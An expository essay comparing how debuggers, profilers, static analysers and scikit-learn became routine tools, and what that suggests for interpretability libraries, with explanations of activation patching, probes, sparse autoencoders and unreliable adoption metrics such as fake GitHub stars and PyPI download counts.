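# How open-source developer tools mature, and what that predicts for interpretability libraries

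## What interpretability libraries do, and how a tool's success can be measured

An interpretability library is a software package for reading, explaining or altering the internal computation of a trained neural network. Developers design a training process, and that process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists what researchers hope to gain by looking inside, such as watching AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their behaviour, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. The best-known libraries are open-source Python packages, so anyone may read, use and improve the code. They mainly serve researchers.

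Older developer tools are the closest precedents for what may become of interpretability libraries. Debuggers and profilers help programmers find faults and slow spots in their code. Scikit-learn collects standard machine-learning methods in one Python package. PyTorch and JAX are frameworks for writing and training neural networks. User feedback, steady small repairs and corporate sponsorship are the obvious possible reasons such tools succeeded. The question is which of these, if any, were decisive, and whether interpretability libraries now have the same conditions.

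### One experiment, step by step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. To find out what an activation contributes to the answer, a researcher can replace it with one from a different run and see what changes. This technique is called activation patching.

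*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose parameters are public. The model continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The demonstration uses hooks, which are functions that the researcher attaches to points in the network. Whenever the computation reaches a hook, the function receives the activation there and can copy or replace it. First, the model processes the Eiffel Tower sentence while a hook saves the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower". The model then processes the Colosseum sentence without any changes, as a baseline. Finally, it processes the Colosseum sentence again while a hook at layer 20 replaces the activation at the last fragment of "Colosseum" with the saved one. The later layers use the substituted activation, and the model answers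 "Paris".

The library's part in this is mostly bookkeeping. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that standard machine-learning software is better suited to training models than to dissecting them. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, gives every point of interest a fixed name. In its guide to hooks, *The Hook System*, the model's running state after block 5 is `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model and saves activations under such names, and `run_with_hooks` runs it with the researcher's own functions attached as hooks. A hook left in place also alters later runs, so the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* reminds readers to clear their hooks each time they add one by hand.

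A changed word is a coarse result. Before the model settles on a token it gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and researchers often record the gap between two of them, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let C be that gap in the Colosseum run, E the gap in the Eiffel Tower run and P the gap in the patched run. The effect of the patch is then

(P − C) / (E − C)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it moved the answer all the way. With invented figures of −4 for C, +4 for E and +2 for P, the effect is 0.75. Patched runs do typically land somewhere in between, according to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, whose procedure repeats the measurement for every activation of interest, which yields a map of where the information matters.

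Such a map is easy to misread. The Paris result concerns one location and one pair of sentences, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere too. The choice of pair also determines what a patch traces. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one traces the language. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If either of two components can do a job alone, disrupting only one changes nothing, which can wrongly suggest that neither matters.

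Lincroft and colleagues saw how hard this is for newcomers when thirteen philosophy graduate students tried a related technique, the logit lens, which displays a model's intermediate states as words. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but the students struggled to design experiments to test whether it held in general. Better software can spare such users the programming, but it helps much less with experimental design.

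### Probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability libraries offer methods besides patching, such as probing. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on saved activations to detect whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

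Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. LIME, a well-known example, makes small changes to one input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to estimate each feature's contribution across combinations of features. Both can mislead when features are strongly correlated, and they may rank features quite differently for two classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data. Demand for these scores comes from people who run models. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a library for explaining language models, gives debugging, bias detection and safety as the reasons for wanting them.

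A single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, so its activity has no single meaning. To address this, researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many, hoping that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. They can then patch features instead of neurons.

### Popularity, quality and routine use

*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of 49 works on research software, separates the property people care about, such as scientific impact, from the signals they use as evidence of it. A project's followers are easy to count, but more counting will not show whether the number indicates impact.

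A tool's popularity is the attention it attracts, while its quality is how well it works, including whether its results are correct, its documentation is complete, and code written for an old version still runs on the new one. Quality is hard to measure from outside. A popular tool collects more fault reports than an obscure one because more people run into its faults, so *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) relates the issues that users report to the number of downloads. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues note that a small package may show little activity because it is finished rather than neglected.

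Routine use is the property that matters most here. A tool is in routine use when people who did not build it run it as a normal step of their work and make decisions that depend on the result. A library used only by the laboratory engineers who built it is not in routine use, however often they run it. The trial of PatchLens, in which 21 of 32 newcomers wrote their own prompts, does not show routine use either, because they were taking part in a study and had no work that called for the tool. Attaching an attribution chart to every model report also does not count if the company would have released the model whatever the chart showed. Dependence on the result is the hardest part to observe, since there is little public record of how decisions are made.

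*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that choose among tools built on TransformerLens and write the prompt pairs for patching themselves. Such agents make the test slightly harder to apply, but it can still apply to the people who act on what the agents report.

### What the usual counts measure

No public record shows how much open-source software is routinely used, so people judge it by substitutes. The most visible is the star, which users give a project by clicking a button on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. Some users star a project to bookmark it and others to encourage its author, and they can do either without ever running the code. Still, three in four developers consider stars before using or contributing to a project, according to a finding by Borges and Valente cited in *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026).

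There is therefore a market in fake GitHub stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the site's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that behaved as if they were paid to give stars. In July 2024, about one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars had run a suspected fake-star campaign. Most of the repositories with suspected campaigns were probably disguised malware. But AI projects were the largest group among the non-malicious ones still online, so stars deserve particular suspicion in this field. The researchers also linked 738 published packages to such campaigns, and 70% of these had no other open-source package depending on them.

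Downloads seem closer to use. Python users install most packages from a public index called PyPI, which does not display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate" and "not particularly useful", though the underlying logs are public and widely quoted. The installer keeps local copies of packages, which lowers the count. Automated builds raise it, because a server that rebuilds its software from scratch every night may download every package again. Because of a logging fault, totals from before 26 July 2018 are also too low by about a factor of ten, so a graph that starts earlier can show a jump in adoption that never happened.

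In *PyPI in the face*, the scikit-learn developer Loïc Estève compares the project's roughly 100 million downloads a month with the 1.2 million visitors to its website. The most downloaded release in 2025 dated from Christmas Day 2021. On the day he examined, more than half the downloads came from machines running Amazon's version of Linux, which suggests cloud servers, yet only 10 to 15% of downloads are marked as coming from automated builds. Removing the marked downloads therefore does not leave a count of people, and Estève says he cannot explain everything in the data.

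Mirrors, which are copies of the whole index, also distort the download counts of new packages, because they fetch every package whether or not anybody wants it. In March 2025 the main mirroring program downloaded skore, a young companion package to scikit-learn, 771 times, while the standard installer downloaded it 306 times. According to the website PyPI Stats, mirrors probably inflate the figures for rarely used packages and hide some of the use of common ones. Mirrors could account for much of a young interpretability library's download count.

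Import counts record how many public projects load a package in their code or declare that they depend on it. They are a closer measure of adoption than downloads, because somebody has at least written a program that needs the package. For one Python library used in materials science, *pymatgen* (2026) reports 23.2 million downloads between August 2018 and December 2025, but only 2,713 dependent repositories and 626 dependent packages. Import counts still miss private code, where companies do most of their work, and they count an abandoned notebook the same as a program that runs daily. Dependence can also be indirect. The interpretability package in *MURANO* (2026) relies on two other interpretability libraries for access to models and on scikit-learn for some operations, so its users may install all three without having chosen any of them.

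Import counts can also be faked. In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) found 71,710 spam packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, apparently created to exploit a scheme that rewarded projects based on how many others depended on them. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam. When the researchers also counted indirect dependents, the top 1,000 contained no spam.

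Citations in papers show that researchers thought a tool worth crediting. Papers take months to write and publish, so citation counts lag behind current use. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues add that citation customs differ between disciplines, and that a missing citation often reflects habit rather than lack of use. Citations also miss the engineer who uses a library to fix a model before its release and writes no paper. PyTorch's developers counted mentions in new papers, which made sense for a framework aimed at researchers but would be a poor measure for a tool meant for engineers.

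Swierzy and colleagues recommend watching how a count changes over time and looking for contradictions, such as many dependents but few downloads. They trust inspection by hand more than any single number. Inspecting routine use by hand means finding named users who describe what they did with the result.

### Why famous successes are weak evidence

Better measures of adoption would still not show what causes it. Researchers study PyTorch and scikit-learn because they succeeded, but a habit that successful projects share may be just as common among unsuccessful ones, of which there are many. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that only 10.32 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received a star. If the maintainers of forgotten projects answered their users as promptly as PyTorch's did, prompt answers explain little of PyTorch's success, and studying PyTorch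 alone would not show this.

The suspected causes also tend to occur together. When a project gains a corporate sponsor, it gains paid staff, who fix bugs faster and answer more questions, and the sponsor's engineers become demanding users. If adoption then rises, we cannot tell from that project's history alone how much each change contributed.

Success also brings money and feedback. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) summarises work by Overney and colleagues, who found that projects that ask for and receive donations tend to be more active, mature and popular than others. The donations may have helped, but people also give to software they already rely on. Similarly, a tool needs users before it can receive their complaints.

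Popularity might lead to more popularity. He et al. estimate that 1% more genuine stars in one month is associated with 0.36% more in the next. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested this by randomly choosing which packages to boost. They arranged extra stars for 100 of 622 new Python packages, including 50 bought stars for each of 25 packages, and in a separate trial they downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on later downloads or project activity.

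Earlier experiments with music downloads and crowdfunding did find that an early boost leads to later success. Shen and Sood suggest that developers examine what they adopt more carefully, because a bad choice leaves them with broken software. Their interventions were small, and they cannot rule out smaller effects or the effect of a large campaign. Even so, the result fits a simpler explanation of the correlation, which is that useful software keeps gaining stars because it is useful.

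Researchers can't assign corporate sponsors to tools at random. The next best evidence comes from rival tools that did the same job at the same time but differed in one suspected cause of success, and from projects that had the money or the feedback and still failed. Dates also help, and they are usually public. For example, a sponsor that arrived after a tool's users cannot have attracted them.

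## Debuggers, profilers and bug finders: which became daily tools, 1982 to the present

A debugger pauses a running program so that a programmer can examine its state. A profiler measures where a program spends its time. A static analyser looks for faults by examining the code without running it. All three resemble interpretability libraries in that they produce only information. A framework such as PyTorch gives its user a working model, whereas a profiler produces a table of figures that is useful only if somebody changes the program because of it.

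Only some of these tools became part of ordinary work, though the others were often just as clever. The most useful cases are those in which a company tried the same analysis in two ways, or a new tool did an old tool's job with a fraction of the overhead.

### The cost of looking inside a running program

In 1982 Graham, Kessler and McKusick, three computer scientists at Berkeley, built a profiler to help them speed up a code generator they were writing. Their paper, *gprof*, describes a weakness of simple profiles, which list the time spent in each routine (a named block of code that other code can call). A large program may consist of hundreds of small routines, none of which takes much time by itself. Gprof therefore also counts each routine's time toward the routines that called it.

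To collect the data, the compiler adds a few instructions to the start of every routine, which record where each call came from. Sixty times a second, the operating system also notes which part of the program is running. When the program ends, gprof combines the two records. The total time T charged to a routine r is

T(r) = S(r) + Σ T(e) × C(r,e) / C(e)

where S(r) is the time spent in r itself, the sum runs over every routine e that r calls, C(r,e) is the number of calls from r to e, and C(e) is the number of calls to e from anywhere. In the paper's sample output, a routine spends 0.5 seconds in its own code and 3 seconds in routines that it calls. One caller made four of the ten outside calls to it and bears 1.4 of the 3.5 seconds, and the other caller bears 2.1. The formula assumes that all calls to a routine take equally long, so it can hide a caller whose requests are unusually slow.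 It also works badly for programs in which most routines call each other in circles.

Gprof slowed programs by only 5 to 30%, and programmers only had to set a compiler option to prepare their code for it. They could also test its findings immediately by rewriting the slow routine and profiling again. Graham and colleagues did this with gprof itself until the slowest remaining part was reading its data files.

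Gdb, the debugger of the GNU free-software project, dates from 1986. The user marks a line of code as a breakpoint, and the program halts when it gets there. The user can then read the values of variables, see which routines called which, and continue one line at a time. An ordinary breakpoint takes almost no computing time until the program reaches it. Debugging this way mainly takes the programmer's time and attention, because the programmer has to decide where to stop and what to look at.

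Breakpoints are of little help when the damage happens long before the symptom. A C program can write past the end of an array, corrupt unrelated memory, and crash several minutes later somewhere else. Valgrind catches such errors as they happen by running the program on a simulated processor and adding its own checks to the code. Nethercote and Seward designed it for heavyweight tools, which keep extra information about every value in the program (*Valgrind*). The best known of these, Memcheck, checks every memory access and every computed value. According to an older edition of Valgrind's manual, Memcheck makes a program 10 to 50 times slower, and the simulation alone makes it about four times slower.

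The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, accepted this slowdown for a while. Valgrind had found hundreds of significant bugs for them, according to Chromium Blog's *Testing Chromium* (2011), but it made their tests at least ten times slower. Some tests failed only because they ran out of time, and the servers that test each proposed change could not report back quickly. The wait mattered more than the bill for machine time, since a programmer who has to wait hours for a result will have moved on to something else.

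That post introduced AddressSanitizer, which its developers had released a month earlier. The compiler inserts the tool's checks when it builds the program, so the program doesn't need to run on a simulated processor. A special memory allocator helps detect out-of-bounds accesses. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reports an average slowdown of 73% and says the tool had already found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium. LLVM's current documentation, also titled *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x, which is small enough for a team to run the checks on every change. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's engineers run AddressSanitizer during testing and sometimes on live traffic.

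The two tools are not perfect substitutes. Unlike AddressSanitizer, Memcheck can check a program without a rebuild, and it also detects the use of values that the program never set. The Chromium account comes from people promoting their own replacement, but it is still informative. Chromium's developers knew that Valgrind found real bugs, and they built a faster tool because Valgrind was too slow to use where they most wanted it.

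### Recording a failure and playing it back

Some bugs appear once in a hundred runs and vanish when a programmer tries to watch them. Record-and-replay debugging records one failing run and replays it exactly, as often as needed. Because the replay is exact, the debugger can also appear to run the program backwards, from the crash to the instruction that caused it.

Researchers and companies had built such systems for years, but they were awkward to install. Some recorded an entire virtual machine, and others required a modified operating system or special hardware. Developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted one that worked on an ordinary Linux computer. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the result, rr. During recording, rr saves everything that enters the program from outside, such as the contents of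 files and the timing of interruptions, and during replay it feeds the same things back at the same moments. It runs only one thread at a time so that it doesn't have to record how simultaneous threads interfere with each other.

Recording with rr made four of the five test workloads take between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long. The fifth, a large build that normally uses many processor cores at once, took 7.85 times as long. O'Callahan and colleagues chose this trade-off because they judged that good performance on programs with little parallelism would please more users, especially at Mozilla, than mediocre performance on everything. An early bottleneck was switching between rr and the program each time the program asked the operating system for something. An optimisation that removed most of this switching cut the time to record a set of Firefox tests from 4.66 times that of a normal run to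 1.49 times.

rr's developers put at least as much effort into making it easy to start and hard to break. It needs no special privileges, and on every launch it tests for known faults in the surrounding system and works around them. They did this because "encouraging users to use new tools is difficult under any circumstances". They argue that a recorder that always works on 90% of programs satisfies 90% of users, while one that fails 10% of the time on every program satisfies nobody. By 2017 they had added few features for two years and were mainly keeping rr working as processors and Linux changed. More than a quarter of its 75,000 lines of code were tests.

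Many developers of Firefox, Chromium, LibreOffice and other large programs used rr daily, according to O'Callahan and colleagues, although they give no count. The project had taken perhaps five person-years, mostly paid for by Mozilla. VMware, a much larger company, had offered record-and-replay debugging in one of its products by recording whole virtual machines, but later dropped the feature. VMware may have had other reasons for dropping it, but the comparison suggests that a modest budget was enough for engineers building a tool for their own colleagues. In 2017 the main obstacle to wider use was that the big cloud providers did not give their customers access to a processor feature that rr needs.

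### What programmers do when something breaks

Programmers can have a good debugger and not use it. *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) compared what programmers reported with what they did. In an online survey of 176 developers, 81.3% said they used the debugger in their integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with other tools built in. The researchers also used a plug-in to record the activity of 458 users of two popular IDEs, Eclipse and IntelliJ, over about two months in 2016, and only 28.8% of them started the debugger at all.

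Those who did start the debugger used it briefly and simply. About half of all debugging sessions lasted 40 seconds or less, and debugging took up just under 14% of the time people were active in the IDE. Of the 4,544 breakpoints users set, 4,229 were the plain kind that stops at a given line. In the survey, 60% of debugger users said they used the debugger to watch chosen values, but only 15.2% of the debugger users in the recorded group did.

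The study's only figure for print statements, which are lines added to the code to display a value as the program runs, comes from the survey, because the plug-in could not detect them. In the survey, 71.6% said they used print statements, fewer than said they used the debugger, so the study does not prove that programmers prefer print statements, though people often cite it as proof. The surveyed and recorded groups were almost entirely different people, and half of the recorded group took part for six days or less, so some may have had no difficult bug in that time. Everyone among the most active tenth used the debugger at least once. Interactive debuggers seem to be common but occasional tools, and programmers seem to overstate how much they use the advanced features.

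The survey answers and follow-up interviews help explain why developers still use print statements. They work in every language, require no learning, and leave a history of values on the screen, whereas a debugger shows only the program's current state. Pausing a program with a debugger can also change its behaviour when several threads are running. One experienced developer called the debugger "a complicated beast". Most interviewees had taught themselves to use it, and experience made little difference to which features people used.

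The study also led to a new feature in Eclipse. Users had been asking since 2004 for a breakpoint that prints a message without stopping the program, but the request lay dormant until Beller and colleagues met three leaders of the Eclipse debugger project. The leaders said they had only scattered evidence of how people used their tool, and they built the feature after the meeting. User feedback had been available for twelve years, but the maintainers acted after seeing how a large group of users behaved.

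Hirsch and Hofer (2021), in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, asked 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed and found that they often used only the debugging tools built into their IDE. Memory errors made up 6.9% of the bugs, and concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, made up 8.8%. Both took longer to fix than other bugs. This helps explain how AddressSanitizer and rr, which deal with rare problems that take a long time to solve by hand, found devoted users while most debugging remained simple.

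There is little recent evidence. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) still describes the adoption of advanced debugging tools as lagging, but it bases this on a study by Beller and colleagues and an earlier one. The recordings from 2016 predate AI coding agents, which may not have the same habits as the developers recorded. A complicated interface does not deter an agent, for example, but the agent still has to wait for a slow tool and decide what a result means.

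### Pointing at the faulty line

Academic researchers have long hoped to automate the search for bugs. Tarantula, a well-known technique from 2002, compares tests that pass with tests that fail. It gives each line of code a suspiciousness score:

suspiciousness = f / (f + p)

Here f is the fraction of failing tests that run the line, and p is the fraction of passing tests that run it. A line that only failing tests run scores 1, and a line that every test runs scores 0.5. The programmer gets a list of lines, with the most suspicious first.

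For years researchers judged such techniques by how high the faulty line came in the list. This makes sense only if a programmer works down the list and recognises the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso tested that assumption in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) with graduate students at Georgia Tech, several of whom had worked in industry. Each student had 30 minutes to fix a bug in a version of Tetris (about 2,400 lines) and 30 minutes to fix a harder one in NanoXML, a library for reading structured text files (about 4,400 lines). One group had the ranked list for Tetris and the other had it for NanoXML, and each group used only the ordinary tools in Eclipse for its other task.

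Among the 24 students in this experiment, the list made no significant difference to the average time on either task. The ten who finished both tasks were significantly faster on Tetris with the list (8 minutes 51 seconds, against 14 minutes 28 seconds without it), but showed no clear gain on the harder bug, in NanoXML, where help would have been most valuable. Parnin and Orso then gave another ten students lists with the faulty line in different places. Researchers usually judge such lists by how high the faulty line ranks, but moving it down from 7th to 35th for Tetris, and up from 83rd to 16th for NanoXML, had no significant effect on the students' performance.

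The click records suggest why. Students jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line at some point, but nine of them didn't recognize it and kept searching for another ten minutes on average. In a questionnaire, students asked for the values of variables at each line and an explanation of why the line was listed.

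With two bugs and a few dozen students, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the advantage for the best students comes from a comparison of only ten people. One encouraging sign for the technique was that several students without the list merely suppressed the symptom in Tetris, while nobody with the list did.

Parnin and Orso also describe a more successful tool, Whyline, which lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask a question such as why a rectangle is blue. Whyline shows the code responsible, and the programmer can then ask further questions. In a trial with 20 people and two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger. Whyline's users could follow a chain of causes from something they had seen, while programmers using Tarantula's list had to work out the connection themselves.

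### The same warnings, ignored and then fixed

Static analysers face a different difficulty. They can examine every line of a huge program overnight and produce thousands of warnings that nobody requested.

Infer is a static analyser that grew out of university research on proving programs correct. Facebook bought the start-up behind it in 2013. Facebook's Infer team first ran it every night on all the code of the company's Android app, reviewed the results by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, so the quality of the analysis did not seem to be the cause.

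The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the main code. Infer checked each change when a developer submitted it and posted its warnings as comments beside those of the human reviewers. Developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms as before.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, and they gave two reasons. A warning about old code interrupts a developer's current work, and she has to recall how that code works before she can judge the warning. During review, she already has the code in mind. Warnings on the nightly list also had to reach the right developer, who might have left the company or moved to another project, while a comment on a new change goes straight to the person who wrote it. Infer had to be quick to keep this advantage, so the team aimed for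 an average of 15 to 20 minutes per change. This was possible because Infer can analyse a change without reprocessing the whole program, which could take over an hour. By default, Infer also reported only problems that the change had introduced.

This is unusually good evidence that placement affects use, because so much else stayed the same. Facebook funded and staffed both attempts, so corporate support can't explain the difference. But the bugs differed, because code that has been running for months has already survived testing, and its remaining faults may matter less. Developers surveyed at Google considered 74% of the problems that tools found while they were building their code to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in the main codebase, according to Sadowski and colleagues. Some of the jump at Facebook probably came from catching more important faults, not only from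 better timing.

Google had its own failures with FindBugs, a free Java analyser from two American universities. In 2006 a small team began running it every night and posting the results on a web page. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page. The team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed reports about the worst. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, many of which were correct but not worth the time to fix. They filed bug reports for 1,746, but the company fixed only 640.

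The third attempt put FindBugs into code review, and it also failed. Too many of its comments were unhelpful, and it reported some old problems as new. Each developer could also choose which warnings to see, so people working on the same code saw different results. Google abandoned the arrangement in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Putting a tool in the right place, such as code review, may be necessary for wide use, but it is not sufficient, because unhelpful warnings waste more time when developers cannot avoid them.

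The right place to report a possible bug also depends on whose job it is to act on it. Facebook's security engineers use another analyser, Zoncolan, which can process more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. They accept more false alarms than ordinary developers do, because a missed security hole can do serious damage. They also search through lists of old warnings of the kind that other developers ignored, since looking for security holes is their daily work. In 2019, people acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and it was finding 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs.

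### Keeping false alarms below one in ten

After FindBugs, Google rebuilt its approach around what developers would tolerate. It put the most reliable checks in the compiler, which every engineer must run to build code. Because developers ignored compiler warnings, a failed check stopped the build. To avoid breaking builds of existing code, the tool teams fixed every existing violation before they switched a check on. When they surveyed developers who had received these fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

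Google put less certain checks into Tricorder, which shows the results of many analysers during code review. It allowed up to 10% of Tricorder's warnings to be "effective false positives", Sadowski and colleagues' term for warnings after which the developer did nothing useful. The term includes correct warnings that nobody understood, but not mistaken ones that led to clearer code. Sadowski chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, but it suited developers and is similar to the limits at other companies.

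Tricorder enforces the limit with two buttons. A reviewer who agrees with a warning can click "Please fix", and anyone who finds it unhelpful can click "Not useful", which automatically sends a report to the analyser's developers. If too many clicks are "Not useful", the Tricorder team turns the analyser off until its developers improve it. The team has rarely removed an analyser permanently, but several have gone offline while their developers took out the noisiest parts. In January 2018 Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, code authors applied about 3,000 automatic repairs, and people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times.

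These clicks led to small repairs that the authors might not have thought of. One check warned developers who passed too many values to a certain text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the check was wrong. It was right every time, but those developers did not know that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added that fact to the warning without changing the analysis, and the complaints stopped.

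Feedback worked here because complaints reached people who had the means and a reason to respond. The Eclipse request of 2004 shows what can happen when they don't. Tricorder also made it easy for users to contribute, and 125 of its 146 analysers came from outside the team that ran it. Very few people at Google had known how to write a new check for FindBugs, so a small team had to do everything, including guessing what other engineers needed.

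Technical sophistication, however, did not separate the successes from the failures. Google's widely used checks are mostly simple patterns, and Sadowski and colleagues saw no urgent need for more elaborate methods. Facebook uses techniques close to the research frontier, partly because it wants to catch faults that span many parts of a program. *RacerD Compositional Static Race Detection* describes one of Infer's most advanced checks, but the qualities it lists as important to users are ordinary: the check is fast, handles large programs, needs little setup, and produces reports that developers do not ignore. RacerD led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

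As far as the evidence shows, neither company succeeded by ordering engineers to use its tools. Google's managers did not usually require static analysis, and the tool teams had to justify their funding with figures on problems fixed. Company money paid for infrastructure that few volunteer projects could have built, but it had also paid for the FindBugs web page that hardly anyone visited. An interpretability library is in much the same position as that page if researchers must open it separately, after the decisions about a model have been made.

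### Whether the user can check the answer

Programmers can check the results of bug finders and profilers without trusting the tools. When AddressSanitizer reports that a program used memory it had already released, a programmer can go to the line, fix it, and run the test again to confirm that the error has gone. Someone using a profiler can time the new version of the program. Static warnings are harder to confirm, but a developer who knows the code can usually check them by reading it.

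Explanations of a neural network often lack such a test. Suppose a sparse autoencoder shows a feature labelled "deception" becoming active while a model answers a question. Anyone can repeat the run and confirm that the feature is active, but this does not show whether the label correctly describes what the model is doing, and there is no readable source code to check it against. The students who clicked on the faulty line and kept searching had a program that would eventually work or fail, but someone who reads a wrong explanation of a model may never discover the error.

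The difference is one of degree, since some interpretability results yield predictions that can fail. If an engineer believes that a feature causes a particular kind of error, she can suppress the feature and see whether the error disappears on prompts she has not used before. This resembles fixing a bug and running the tests, and engineers will probably trust tools that support it more readily than tools that only produce a description. Even if the error disappears, the explanation may still be wrong, because the test only shows that the intervention works on those prompts.

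Google's remedy for false alarms would also be less reliable here. The 10% limit depends on developers' opinions of each warning, and the weekly complaints about the text-formatting check show that developers can be wrong even about ordinary code. In that case, examining the code could establish who was right. With an explanation of a model, users might approve of a plausible story as readily as a true one, and a "Not useful" button could then remove correct but puzzling explanations.

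## scikit-learn, 2007 to 2026: a common interface, strict admission and mixed funding

Scikit-learn started as a student's summer project and became one of the most widely used machine-learning packages with very few paid developers. It had no company behind it like Google or Facebook, which could pay for their bug finders and try them out on their own engineers.

### From a summer project to a company

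David Cournapeau began scikit-learn in 2007 under Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays students to work on open-source software. Matthieu Brucher worked on it later that year for his thesis, after which there was little activity. In 2010 four researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, took it over and made the first public release on 1 February, according to the project's *About us* page. One of the four, Gaël Varoquaux, still helps lead it.

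By 2013 the project had 183 contributors and hundreds of citations in scientific papers, and its online documentation had 37,000 visitors a month. It had few paid developers. From 2010 to 2017 Inria funded one full-time developer at a time, and universities and Google's student programme paid for a few others, according to scikit-learn's *Institutional support* page. *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development* (Osborne, 2024) reports that Inria had spent roughly €1.5 million on the project by the time of the study.

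Large companies began funding scikit-learn in 2018, when the project formed a consortium at Inria's foundation. Members paid an annual fee, and over the years they included Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia, the insurer AXA and the fashion house Chanel. In November 2021 the French government announced a €32 million grant to expand the library and related tools. Two years later Inria spun off a company, Probabl, and the maintainers on Inria's staff became co-founders.

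The consortium began eight years after the first release, so it cannot have attracted the early users. Inria's support came early enough that it could have helped, but it covered only a few salaries, office space and events. Later funding may still have kept the project going, and maintainers told Osborne that its survival had never been certain.

In 2026 Probabl employs 11 scikit-learn contributors, and Nvidia employs one maintainer full-time. Two charitable funders, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Wellcome Trust, support another four people, one of whom is also partly funded by the software consultancy Quansight Labs. Nine of these 16 people are among the project's 19 maintainers, and seven of the nine work for Probabl. The other seven people write documentation, look after the community or contribute code. The project lists no current funder for the remaining ten maintainers, one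 of whom lost his funding in 2026 when Microsoft stopped paying for his work. Nvidia also sponsors the project, and NASA, Chanel, the bank BNP Paribas and the tyre maker Michelin contribute money too.

### One interface for many algorithms

Most machine-learning algorithms learn from examples and then predict new cases. In scikit-learn, `fit` does the learning, `predict` makes the predictions, and `transform` converts data into another form. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. `X_train` is a table with a row for each past loan and a column for each fact about it, `y_train` records whether each borrower repaid, and `X_test` is a table of new applications.

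```
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
model = LogisticRegression()

model.fit(X_train, y_train)
predictions = model.predict(X_test)
```

Logistic regression gives each column a weight and adds up the results. The bank may want to compare it with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Only the first two lines change:

```
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier
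model = RandomForestClassifier()
```

The two algorithms share little mathematics, but the rest of the program stays the same. A beginner can leave the parentheses empty because every setting has a reasonable default.

Data preparation follows the same pattern. A `StandardScaler` computes the average and spread of each column when the user calls `fit` on the training data, and `transform` then uses them to rescale new data. A user can chain such steps with a model into a pipeline, which also has `fit` and `predict`. Every model that makes predictions also has a `score` method, which usually compares its predictions with known answers and returns a number, where higher is better. A search tool can therefore try many settings for a whole pipeline and keep the best, whichever algorithms the pipeline contains.

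*API design for machine learning software* (2013), by scikit-learn developers Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, explains two decisions that let outsiders' models work directly in scikit-learn pipelines and searches. First, scikit-learn accepts any object that has the right methods and follows the conventions, even if its author used none of scikit-learn's own code, an approach called duck typing. Second, it represents data as ordinary NumPy arrays, the tables of numbers that most scientific Python programs already used, so nobody had to convert data into a special format.

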